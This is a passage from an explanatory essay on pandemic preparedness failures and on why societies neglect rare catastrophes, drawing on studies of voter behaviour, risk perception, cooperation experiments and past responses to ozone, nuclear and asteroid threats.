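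WHO set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia. In May 2021, the panel reported that governments had never acted on most of the recommendations in 16 reports by 11 high-level commissions since 2009. It also called February 2020 a lost month because most countries waited to see what would happen after WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

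### Planning for flu

Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK's COVID-19 inquiry, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with flu. The planners assumed nobody could stop a flu pandemic from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and managing the dead. Britain had spent £424 million on Tamiflu, a flu drug that does not work against coronaviruses, but had no way to test people and trace their contacts on a large scale. When COVID-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy and then ordered a lockdown, which no British exercise had tested.

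Planning for flu was sensible in itself, since flu had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Hallett agrees that it was the largest predictable risk, and she accepts expert evidence that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown virus on this scale. But an expert witness told the inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. A second dangerous coronavirus, MERS, had appeared in 2012 and killed about a third of its known patients.

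In February 2016, British officials rehearsed for a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, which simulated 50 cases of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in England. Participants asked how South Korea had handled a real MERS outbreak the year before, and discussed quarantine in hotels. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing paper or the quarantine plan. England did open four specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with eight beds in total.

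### Masks and vaccines

During the 2009 pandemic, the US government handed out about 85 million N95 respirators, masks that filter out fine particles, from its national stockpile and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95s and 30 million surgical masks, roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion officials thought the country would need in a year of severe pandemic.

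The stockpile's managers had to prepare for many threats on a budget of around half a billion dollars a year, and for much of the decade they spent nearly half of it on anthrax vaccine. Voters were also unlikely to notice whether the stockpile was full. Replacing the 85 million N95s would have cost about $85 million, at roughly a dollar each. But that was only 2.4% of the estimated need of 3.5 billion masks, so it would have supplied hospitals for a few weeks at most. The larger failure was having no way to make masks quickly domestically. In 2018 a manufacturer gave the health department a design for a machine that could make 1.5 million N95s a day, but the department did not buy one.

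Work on coronavirus vaccines ran out of money too. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, vaccine scientists in Houston, had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials in 2016 but could not find a funder. SARS had not infected anyone since 2004. Nobody knows whether the vaccine would have protected people against COVID-19, but trials would at least have shown how safe such vaccines were. Hotez and Bottazzi later used the same approach to make a COVID-19 vaccine, which India authorised in December 2021, a year after other countries authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines.

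In 2016 an international commission of health and finance experts proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on pandemic preparedness worldwide. The International Monetary Fund later estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, enough to fund the commission's proposal for about 3,000 years, though the extra spending would not have prevented all of that loss.

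### Testing the preparedness index

The Global Health Security Index, which two American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit published in October 2019, scored 195 countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The table compares some of its rankings with reported COVID-19 deaths.

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score | Deaths per million by the end of 2021 (rounded) |
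|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 2,500 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 77.9 | 2,200 |
| Australia | 4 | 75.5 | 90 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 110 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 10 |

Early studies of many countries found that higher scores on the Global Health Security Index did not go with fewer COVID-19 deaths, and sometimes went with more. These raw comparisons are misleading because countries with high scores count their dead more carefully and have more old people, whom COVID-19 was much more likely to kill. The results also depend on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in Britain and the larger EU countries, higher scores went with more deaths early in the pandemic but with fewer by July 2021.

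Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths that nobody recorded as COVID-19, and calculated a ratio for each country:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ(uᵢ × pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the number of people in age group i and uᵢ is the COVID-19 death rate of Americans in that group. The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice that many deaths.

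The correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age correction and −0.39 after it, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths once age was taken into account. After allowing for income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio about 0.21 lower. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found a similar shift with corrections first for missing data and then for age.

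The correlation of −0.39 is modest support for the index, as it means that the scores account for about 15% of the variation between countries. Ledesma and colleagues did not get the same result with estimates of excess deaths from WHO or The Economist. Their main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, and by then countries had been fighting the pandemic for over a year. Some of the researchers also work for an organisation that publishes the index.

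*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) found no meaningful link in 177 countries between scores on the 2019 Global Health Security Index and either the rate of infection or the share of infected people who died, after adjusting for age, income, obesity and other factors. Trust predicted infections much better. If the relationship is causal, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between people would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%. That assumption is very uncertain, since trusting countries also tend to be more equal and less corrupt.

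The index may mostly measure how rich and well run a country is. In the data of Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness correlated much more strongly with the death ratio (−0.60) than emergency planning did (−0.27). *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021, but the link was weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone. So the scores would have helped little in predicting whether Britain would do better than South Korea. They measured a country's capacity to respond, and much depended in early 2020 on whether its government used that capacity.

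### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a South Korean man returned from the Middle East with MERS. The virus spread through crowded hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. For weeks the government refused to name the affected hospitals. Officials quarantined about 17,000 people before the outbreak ended.

South Korea's government then added isolation rooms and spare hospital beds and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. New laws let regulators approve tests in an emergency and gave health officials more access to phone and bank-card records for tracing contacts. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four known cases of COVID-19, officials asked companies to start making tests, and they approved the first test eight days later. By the end of 2021, South Korea had about a twentieth as many COVID-19 deaths per person as the United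 States. Most of its later deaths came in 2022, after the great majority of adults had received a vaccine.

South Korea had other advantages. Its only land border is closed, so it could control arrivals almost like an island, and its people were already used to wearing masks. But Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, also prepared well and contained the virus early. Both governments acted after a smaller outbreak had killed their own citizens. British officials studied South Korea's MERS outbreak from a distance and never wrote the briefing paper.

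### Vaccines in under a year

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine on 2 December. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

The first two COVID-19 vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs a person's own cells to make the virus's spike protein so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Manufacturers need only the virus's genetic sequence to begin, but the spike tends to change shape, which can make a vaccine less effective. American researchers studying MERS had found that two small changes keep the protein in its original shape, and both vaccines used that discovery.

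The American government had spent at least $337 million on mRNA vaccine research before the pandemic, according to a 2023 study by Hussain Lalani and colleagues. Governments and charities laid more of the groundwork after the Ebola epidemic by founding the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) to pay for vaccines with no commercial market. CEPI started in January 2017 with $460 million. It was already funding a MERS vaccine at Oxford University, whose scientists reused the design against COVID-19. By 23 January 2020, it had also agreed to fund an early COVID-19 vaccine from the American company Moderna.

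Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. This success was only partly due to preparation. BioNTech, the German company behind the first authorised mRNA vaccine, had worked mainly on cancer, and governments spent tens of billions of dollars once the emergency began. Still, a few hundred million dollars of early research probably did more good than all the pandemic exercises.

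### What governments have done since

Britain has acted on some of the inquiry's advice. Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, and in the autumn of 2025 the government held a large one, Exercise Pegasus, this time with a scenario that did not involve flu.

International reform has been slower. On 20 May 2025 WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It is meant to settle a long-standing issue, which is that scientists need countries to share samples of new viruses quickly and poorer countries want vaccines in return. At the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Under the agreement, participating companies would offer WHO 20% of their vaccines, tests and drugs during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation.

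Countries left the details of sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex, and they cannot sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they adopt the annex. They missed their first deadline in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from African countries and the European Union. Both include binding contracts, but they differ on who would hold the samples and genetic data and on when a company's duty to share begins. Negotiators also disagree about whether to write full contracts into the annex or let WHO negotiate them with each manufacturer. Talks in September ended without consensus, and some delegates saw no reason to rush, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). In November the negotiators again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate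 commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). After the annex is adopted, 60 countries must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the World Health Organization (WHO) on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The United States had been WHO's largest donor, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, arguing that the technology did not protect well enough against respiratory infections.

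International funding for pandemic preparedness remains far below what experts have asked for. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed an extra $10.5 billion a year. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank launched that year to help poorer countries prepare, had raised about $3 billion by the end of 2024, enough to cover less than four months of that need.

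## Why rare catastrophes are neglected

Preparing for a pandemic costs far less than having one, and searching for asteroids costs less still, yet governments underfunded both for years. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues that people neglect such dangers because they are so large and so rare.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener's *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) starts from the "tragedy of the commons", the overuse of a shared resource such as a fishery. Societies often solve this problem, and Wiener explained how in a 2005 review of Diamond's *Collapse* and Richard Posner's *Catastrophe*. As a resource runs short, its price usually rises, so people notice and have time to agree on quotas or taxes. If one rule fails, they can try another.

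A rare catastrophe may give no warning and allow no second chance. Wiener calls the resulting neglect and mismanagement the tragedy of the uncommons, and gives three causes. The first is the unavailability heuristic. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, so a disaster that nobody alive has seen hardly seems real. The second is mass numbing, in which sympathy does not keep up with the number of victims. The third is underdeterrence, where the people who create or ignore the risk have too little to fear from courts or voters.

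Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, concludes that governments should act in advance against events that might end civilisation, because these are too devastating for anyone to wait and learn from them. Wiener thinks this is a better argument for precaution than the usual appeal to uncertainty, because governments can handle many uncertain risks by trial and error. For example, they can approve a new drug for a few patients, watch what happens and revise the rules.

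Critics object that precautions create risks of their own. Wiener agrees, noting that a mission to deflect an asteroid could instead break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. Real precautions have backfired too. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with greenhouse gases, and fear of a German atomic bomb led to an American one. Wiener recommends weighing the new risks as carefully as the old, even when they are also unlikely and catastrophic, and seeking measures that reduce several risks at once. American car airbags, for example, saved adults but killed some children, until safety rules put children in the back seat and engineers designed smarter airbags.

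This answer is sensible but hard to apply to remote dangers. Wiener admits that the number of imaginable catastrophes grows as people consider less likely ones. People have to ignore some, and may ignore a real one.

### Large numbers and missing memories

In 1997 the psychologist Paul Slovic, with David Fetherstonhaugh and others, tested whether people value lives less when more are at stake by asking participants how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. Participants in effect valued a life at about $1,100 in the smaller problem and $100 in the larger. Numbing to large numbers may not be the whole explanation, since people also like to solve a large share of a problem, and the median answer fell from 60% of those threatened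 in the smaller problem to about 34% in the larger.

In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), the political scientist Matthew Rendall cites another result from the same research, in which people judged a war that killed eight times as many people to be only twice as large. If perceived size grows as the cube root of the number of deaths (∛8 = 2), a war that killed a thousand times as many would seem only ten times as large. Nobody knows whether this pattern holds for billions of deaths.

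Rendall also describes how long quiet periods make people complacent. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA officials had grown relaxed about small flaws in its design because so many flights had succeeded.

However, people do think the worst catastrophes are possible. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%. The median in a survey of 80 specialists was 6%. On this evidence, the public and experts hardly differ about the probability, although Wiener expects experts to worry more about rare catastrophes.

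They may differ more about priorities. American participants ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight issues, just behind law and order. Their median answer was that extinction would have to be 30% likely before it deserved to be society's top priority. Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's minds in an experiment with 1,000 Americans, first asking some of them the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of a million people. This lowered their median threshold for extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% among the others. But when participants had to divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare, this group did not give extinction significantly higher priority than the others did. Better information about the odds would therefore probably not be enough to end the neglect.

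### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra studied whether American voters reward presidents for preventing disasters. They combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes for about 3,100 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood barriers and hurricane planning.

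Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. When relief rose from $1 to $10 per resident in a county, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

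Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms, an extra $6.7 million, reduced damage in the following term by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so this saved $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Flood barriers keep working for years, so the researchers also counted later savings, assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, which raised the return to about $15 per dollar. That figure is an average for projects the government chose to fund, and the next project it could have funded would probably have returned less.

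These results support Wiener's view of politics but raise a problem for his view of learning. Floods and storms are common, and in 95% of cases a county had suffered at least one damaging event in the three years before an election, yet its voters still did not reward prevention. *Preparation versus relief* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2021) describes a study in which Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that people opposed preparedness spending because they misunderstood its advantages, not because they lacked experience with disasters. South Korea prepared well after its MERS outbreak, so experience can help, but it does not always do so.

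Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, not shared benefits such as clearing debris. This suggests that voters give little reward for public goods in general, which would affect asteroid surveys and vaccine research even if asteroid impacts and pandemics were common.

Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, who concluded that legislators wrongly assume the public prefers relief. Healy and Malhotra's results are stronger evidence about elections, because people can approve of flood barriers without voting for whoever built them. But more people might vote for a politician who built barriers and told them about it.

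### Lives that nobody expects to lose

Suppose road accidents kill about 100 people every year, while a laboratory has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills a million. Both risks average 100 deaths a year. Marc Lipsitch, Nicholas Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2016 that society usually takes more care to prevent the predictable deaths. They found no ethical reason to treat the two groups of deaths differently.

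Some researchers argue that common statistical methods tend to underestimate small probabilities. For example, a laboratory with a 99.5% chance of going 50 years without a particular accident would probably have no such accident on its record, so an inspector who relied on that record would put the risk at zero.

They also argue that it can be rational for people to act as if a small risk were even smaller. For example, a company worth $100 million might own a factory that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year. It would lose money by spending $1 million a year to remove the danger, even though the public would gain ten times that amount. Montana's mining companies similarly escaped their cleanup costs through bankruptcy.

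Officials have a similar incentive. One who serves for five years has only a 0.05% chance of being in office when a 1-in-10,000-a-year disaster happens, but has to pay for prevention out of this year's budget. The unfilled American mask stockpile is one example.

Lipsitch and colleagues point out that risks can become predictable when a government adds them up. If 10,000 factories each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident each year, the country should expect about one accident a year. The government can then regulate the factories or make them buy insurance, so that each owner pays for the risk. This is much harder if only a few organisations could cause the disaster, or if it would bankrupt the insurers too. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants courts to hold AI developers liable for harm, acknowledges that liability is useless if "no one is alive to sue or be sued".

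### Nuclear war as a predictable surprise

Rendall calls nuclear war a "predictable surprise", a term Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins coined for disasters that catch leaders unprepared even though they had all the information they needed. He thinks the yearly chance of nuclear war is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At 1% a year, a war is more likely than not within a lifetime, but the chance during a four-year presidential term is only about 4%. Each government can reasonably hope that war will not happen during its term, and Rendall fears that governments will go on thinking this until a war breaks out.

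People can neglect a catastrophic risk without making any mistake. Rendall draws on the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's idea of front-loaded goods, which bring benefits now and leave most of the harm to later generations. Countries with nuclear weapons gain status and, many people believe, a lower risk of conventional war, but most of the people who would suffer from a nuclear war may not have been born yet. A generation that cared only about itself might therefore keep the weapons even if it understood the danger perfectly.

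Surveys show that many people consider nuclear war a serious danger. In 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at almost 50%. In three Russian surveys between 2015 and 2018, at least three-quarters of respondents said that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction. But when researchers in the 1980s asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, they most often said that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now.

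Rendall's claim that catastrophe is inevitable is true only if the annual risk of nuclear war does not keep falling. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every 20 years, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 25%. Rendall accepts that major political change could prevent such a war, and mentions Gorbachev as a leader who took the danger seriously. The arms cuts that followed show that neglect is not constant, though Rendall is right that most leaders since have treated the problem as less urgent.

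### Overreaction to vivid dangers

People also worry too much about some unlikely dangers. Yudkowsky (2008) cites a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who found that people greatly overestimate how often rare causes of death occur. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Sunstein points out that driving is more dangerous, so the switch probably led to more deaths. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later estimated that it caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in a year.

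*The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Some were asked about a risk of 1 in 100,000 and others about a risk of 1 in a million. Students offered more to remove the larger risk when the question described cancer plainly, but about the same for either risk when it described the death in gruesome detail.

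Rarity alone does not explain neglect. Berger and colleagues argue that people tend to do too little before a new kind of disaster and too much just after it. Wiener's argument works best for dangers nobody has seen, such as an asteroid destroying a city. It works less well for plane crashes, which are rare for any one passenger but which everybody has seen in pictures. It also fits climate change less well, because rising temperatures give a gradual signal.

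A vivid disaster can also draw money away from preparing for others. Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters, excluding firefighting grants, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. They think a shift in focus towards terrorism explains the fall. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, less than a year after the 2004 election.

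### When neglect may be rational

In *Averting Catastrophes* (2014), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show that preventing every catastrophe may be a mistake, even if preventing each one would pass a cost-benefit test by itself.

In their model, catastrophes happen at random and each permanently reduces consumption. Let w be the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to prevent one catastrophe while the others remain possible, and let τ be the share they would actually have to give up. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends prevention whenever w is greater than τ.

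Suppose there are three equally bad, unrelated catastrophes, each with w = 20% and τ = 18%. Each passes the test. The total effect depends on how strongly people dislike losses, which economists measure with a number called relative risk aversion. If that number is 2, preventing n of the three catastrophes is as good as multiplying consumption by:

(1 + n × w/(1 − w)) × (1 − τ)ⁿ

Here w/(1 − w) is 0.25 and 1 − τ is 0.82.

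| Catastrophes prevented | Calculation | Equivalent change in consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 × 0.82 | +2.5% |
| 2 | 1.50 × 0.82² | +0.9% |
| 3 | 1.75 × 0.82³ | −3.5% |

The best choice is to prevent one of the three catastrophes, and preventing all three is worse than doing nothing. People value protection against one catastrophe more when they expect others to make them poorer. Once they have removed one threat, they would give up only 16.7% of consumption to remove another, but removing it costs 18%.

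Martin and Pindyck also describe a case with three unequal catastrophes. The benefit of preventing one of them far exceeds the cost, while for the other two the margin is smaller. The best policy is nevertheless to prevent only the other two.

These results depend on prevention being very expensive. If w were 2% and τ 1.8% in the example, society should prevent all three catastrophes. Real precautions are often much cheaper. The extra pandemic spending that experts proposed in 2016 was about 0.006% of the world economy, and the asteroid search cost far less. Martin and Pindyck's argument is therefore a weak excuse for governments' neglect of pandemics or asteroids. It matters more for climate change, where a fast response could cost a noticeable share of income.

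People may run out of attention before they run out of money. Rendall cites researchers who think people have a "finite pool of worry" and struggle to focus on several dangers at once. He suspects that nuclear war now competes with climate change for public concern.

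## What separated timely responses from late ones

People acted on some dangers much sooner than others. American biologists had safety rules for gene splicing within three years of the first public warning, while governments took 32 years to agree on binding limits for carbon dioxide. The table lists the seven cases from the fastest response to the slowest.

| Case | First credible public warning | First binding measure | Response lag | Adequate? | Has it lasted? |
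|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | US research guidelines, 1976 | 3 years | Probably | Yes, much relaxed |
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | Yes, from 1992 | Yes |
| Pandemics | 1992 | Revised health regulations, 2005 | 13 years | No | Yes |
| Nuclear arms race | 1945 | Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 18 years | No | The test ban has; limits on arsenals ended in 2026 |
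| Asteroids | 1980 | US search law, 2005 | 25 years | Only for the largest asteroids | Yes |
| Climate change | 1965 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 32 years | No | Kyoto's limits have lapsed |
| International control of atomic energy | 1945 | None | – | No | – |

Several of these dates are judgements. The ozone date is the firmest, because Molina and Rowland's paper was the first to explain how CFCs would destroy ozone. Counting from Hansen's testimony in 1988 instead of the 1965 report would cut the climate lag to 9 years, shorter than the lag for ozone. Counting from NASA's 1992 report would cut the asteroid lag to 13 years. For the arms race, a stricter standard might count the first limits on arsenals, in 1972, as the response, which would make the lag 27 years.

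The gene-splicing guidelines and the asteroid law were American, while the other measures were international. If national measures count for every threat, the response time for ozone is close to that for gene splicing, since the United States banned most CFC sprays in under four years. The response to climate change is still slow, because it took 25 years for Finland to introduce its carbon tax.

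Responses are better judged by their adequacy than by their speed. Governments revised the health regulations as quickly as they agreed on the Montreal Protocol, but most were unprepared for COVID-19. Rhodes and Kemp, in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, also conclude that the international rules on nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics are often of doubtful effectiveness. That leaves the ozone treaty, the search for the largest asteroids and, with less confidence, the gene-splicing rules as adequate responses. The danger from gene splicing turned out to be so small that almost any rules would have been adequate.

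### Whose effort counts

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argues that some kinds of protection are easier to supply than others. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he divides them by whose effort counts. Sometimes one country's best effort can protect everybody. Sometimes only the total effort matters, and sometimes everyone's safety is limited by the weakest participant's effort.

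Asteroid defence needs a single best effort, as the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. One country can find an asteroid and push it away, and the whole world benefits. Ozone and climate protection depend on the combined effort of all countries, because a tonne of gas does the same harm wherever it comes from.

Control of atomic energy in 1946 would have required every country to comply, since a country with a secret arsenal would have had every disarmed country at its mercy. The gene-splicing moratorium also required every laboratory to comply, because a dangerous organism could have escaped from any of them. The nuclear arms race posed a similar problem but had only two main participants.

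Pandemics combine two of these problems. Containing an outbreak depends on the weakest participant. Chinese officials kept the SARS outbreak secret at first. Barrett points out that they had no legal duty to report it, because the old health regulations covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. A vaccine, by contrast, needs only one successful developer, and vaccines were the best part of the response to COVID-19. Stockpiled masks mainly protect the country that buys them, so free-riding between countries can't explain why the United States had so few.

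Barrett's types don't predict the outcomes by themselves. Ozone and climate protection both depended on total effort, but only ozone protection succeeded. A single defector could have ruined either the gene-splicing moratorium or the Baruch Plan, yet scientists kept the moratorium while the Baruch Plan failed.

The eradication of smallpox also depended on the weakest participant, because any country that still had the disease could reinfect the others. Foreign donors paid about $98 million towards it. By the estimates in Barrett's chapter, the United States alone then saved about $150 million a year, mostly because it could stop vaccinating. It could have paid the entire foreign share and recovered the money within a year. Yet voluntary donations only trickled in, and the campaign nearly failed. Barrett suspects that governments did not understand how much they would gain.

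### The threshold experiment

Fear of a shared catastrophe might be enough to make countries cooperate. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this using a game with 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who were not told that it was about climate change.

The students played in groups of ten. Each had €31 and could spend €11 of it on chips that represented protective effort. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 apiece and another ten at €1 apiece. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

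In some groups the students knew the threshold was 150 chips. In others they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and a spinning wheel set the number after they had bought their chips. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the students knew the size of the loss.

| Threshold | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
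| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when students didn't know where the catastrophe would begin, but uncertainty about how bad it would be made little difference. With a known threshold, each student's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine bought theirs, a student who held back one €1 chip would save 95 cents and lose €15. In such a case, Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, "nature herself enforces an agreement."

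An uncertain threshold removes that penalty. Once a group had 100 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This was worth 15 cents to each student (1% of €15), and the chip's ordinary return added 5 cents. A €1 chip therefore returned €2 to the group but only 20 cents to its buyer. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups on average proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

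Later experiments mostly support this result but make it less stark. Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). No group succeeded when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but four in ten did when it lay between 145 and 155, as summarized in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025).

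Hurlstone and colleagues ran a longer game, of ten rounds, with 240 people in groups of six at a university in Western Australia. Players could see what everyone else had paid. Groups paid an average of $119 when they knew the threshold was $120, and $101 when they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. This was a much smaller drop than in Magdeburg, perhaps because every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first hundred chips in the Magdeburg game did not.

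When the threshold was uncertain, paying $120 would have been enough half the time, but only 30% of groups paid that much, compared with 90% of groups that knew the threshold. In another version, players learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, and 70% of groups then reached $120. A wider range, $84 to $156, raised the share only to 40%. With only ten groups in each version, the improvement from 30% to 70% could be due to chance.

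In a game modelled on the Paris Agreement, naming and shaming led players to promise more, but they barely contributed more, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

How students behave when risking €15 is weak evidence of how governments behave, since governments can sign binding treaties. But in none of the seven cases could anyone locate a threshold to within a few per cent, so fear of crossing one was unlikely to keep countries cooperating by itself. The ozone negotiators did not rely on it and also threatened to restrict trade. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a trade ban can make countries cooperate as a known threshold would, because once most countries have joined a treaty, staying out leaves a country worse off than joining. The Montreal Protocol's threat was believable because its members themselves wanted to keep CFC factories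 from moving abroad.

### Three nuclear accidents

A warning shot may not be enough to break such a deadlock, though many people expect it to be. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a shock changes policy only when a workable proposal and favourable politics are already in place. Three accidents at nuclear power stations fit his view quite well.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes the harm as too small to measure, but about 140,000 people fled the area. American regulators tightened their rules, and the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. No treaty followed, because the accident exposed faults that the United States could fix alone.

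On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. About 30 people died within three months, and radioactive fallout drifted across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By the end of September, countries had adopted two treaties, one requiring governments to report nuclear accidents quickly and the other organising help after them. Countries from both Cold War blocs already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had published voluntary guidelines on reporting and assistance in the previous two years.

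In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and Germany decided to close its own, but governments agreed only on a voluntary international action plan. Switzerland later proposed a binding duty to upgrade older reactors, but in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

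Fukushima had a clear cause, worldwide attention and an experienced agency ready to act. But it did little harm abroad, and the treaties on reporting and assistance already existed. Upgrading old reactors would have cost their owners a great deal, whereas the treaties adopted after Chernobyl did not require anyone to improve a reactor. Comparing the two accidents suggests that a warning shot speeds up cheap measures that fill an obvious gap in cooperation between countries, but gives less reason to expect expensive ones.

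Warning shots also get credit for things they did not cause. AI Impacts lists the 1985 Vienna Convention as a result of the discovery of the ozone hole, but governments signed it two months before British scientists reported the hole.

### Conditions that fail to separate the cases

Several of the failures came after a visible warning shot. Hiroshima made the danger of atomic war vivid, and SARS was a small coronavirus outbreak 17 years before COVID-19. The quickest response, the gene-splicing rules, came without a prior accident. A warning shot can still matter a great deal in a country it has hurt, as MERS did in South Korea.

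Clear attribution doesn't separate timely responses from late ones either. Everyone knew what had destroyed Hiroshima, yet the response to nuclear weapons came late. Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that tied the ozone hole to chlorine.

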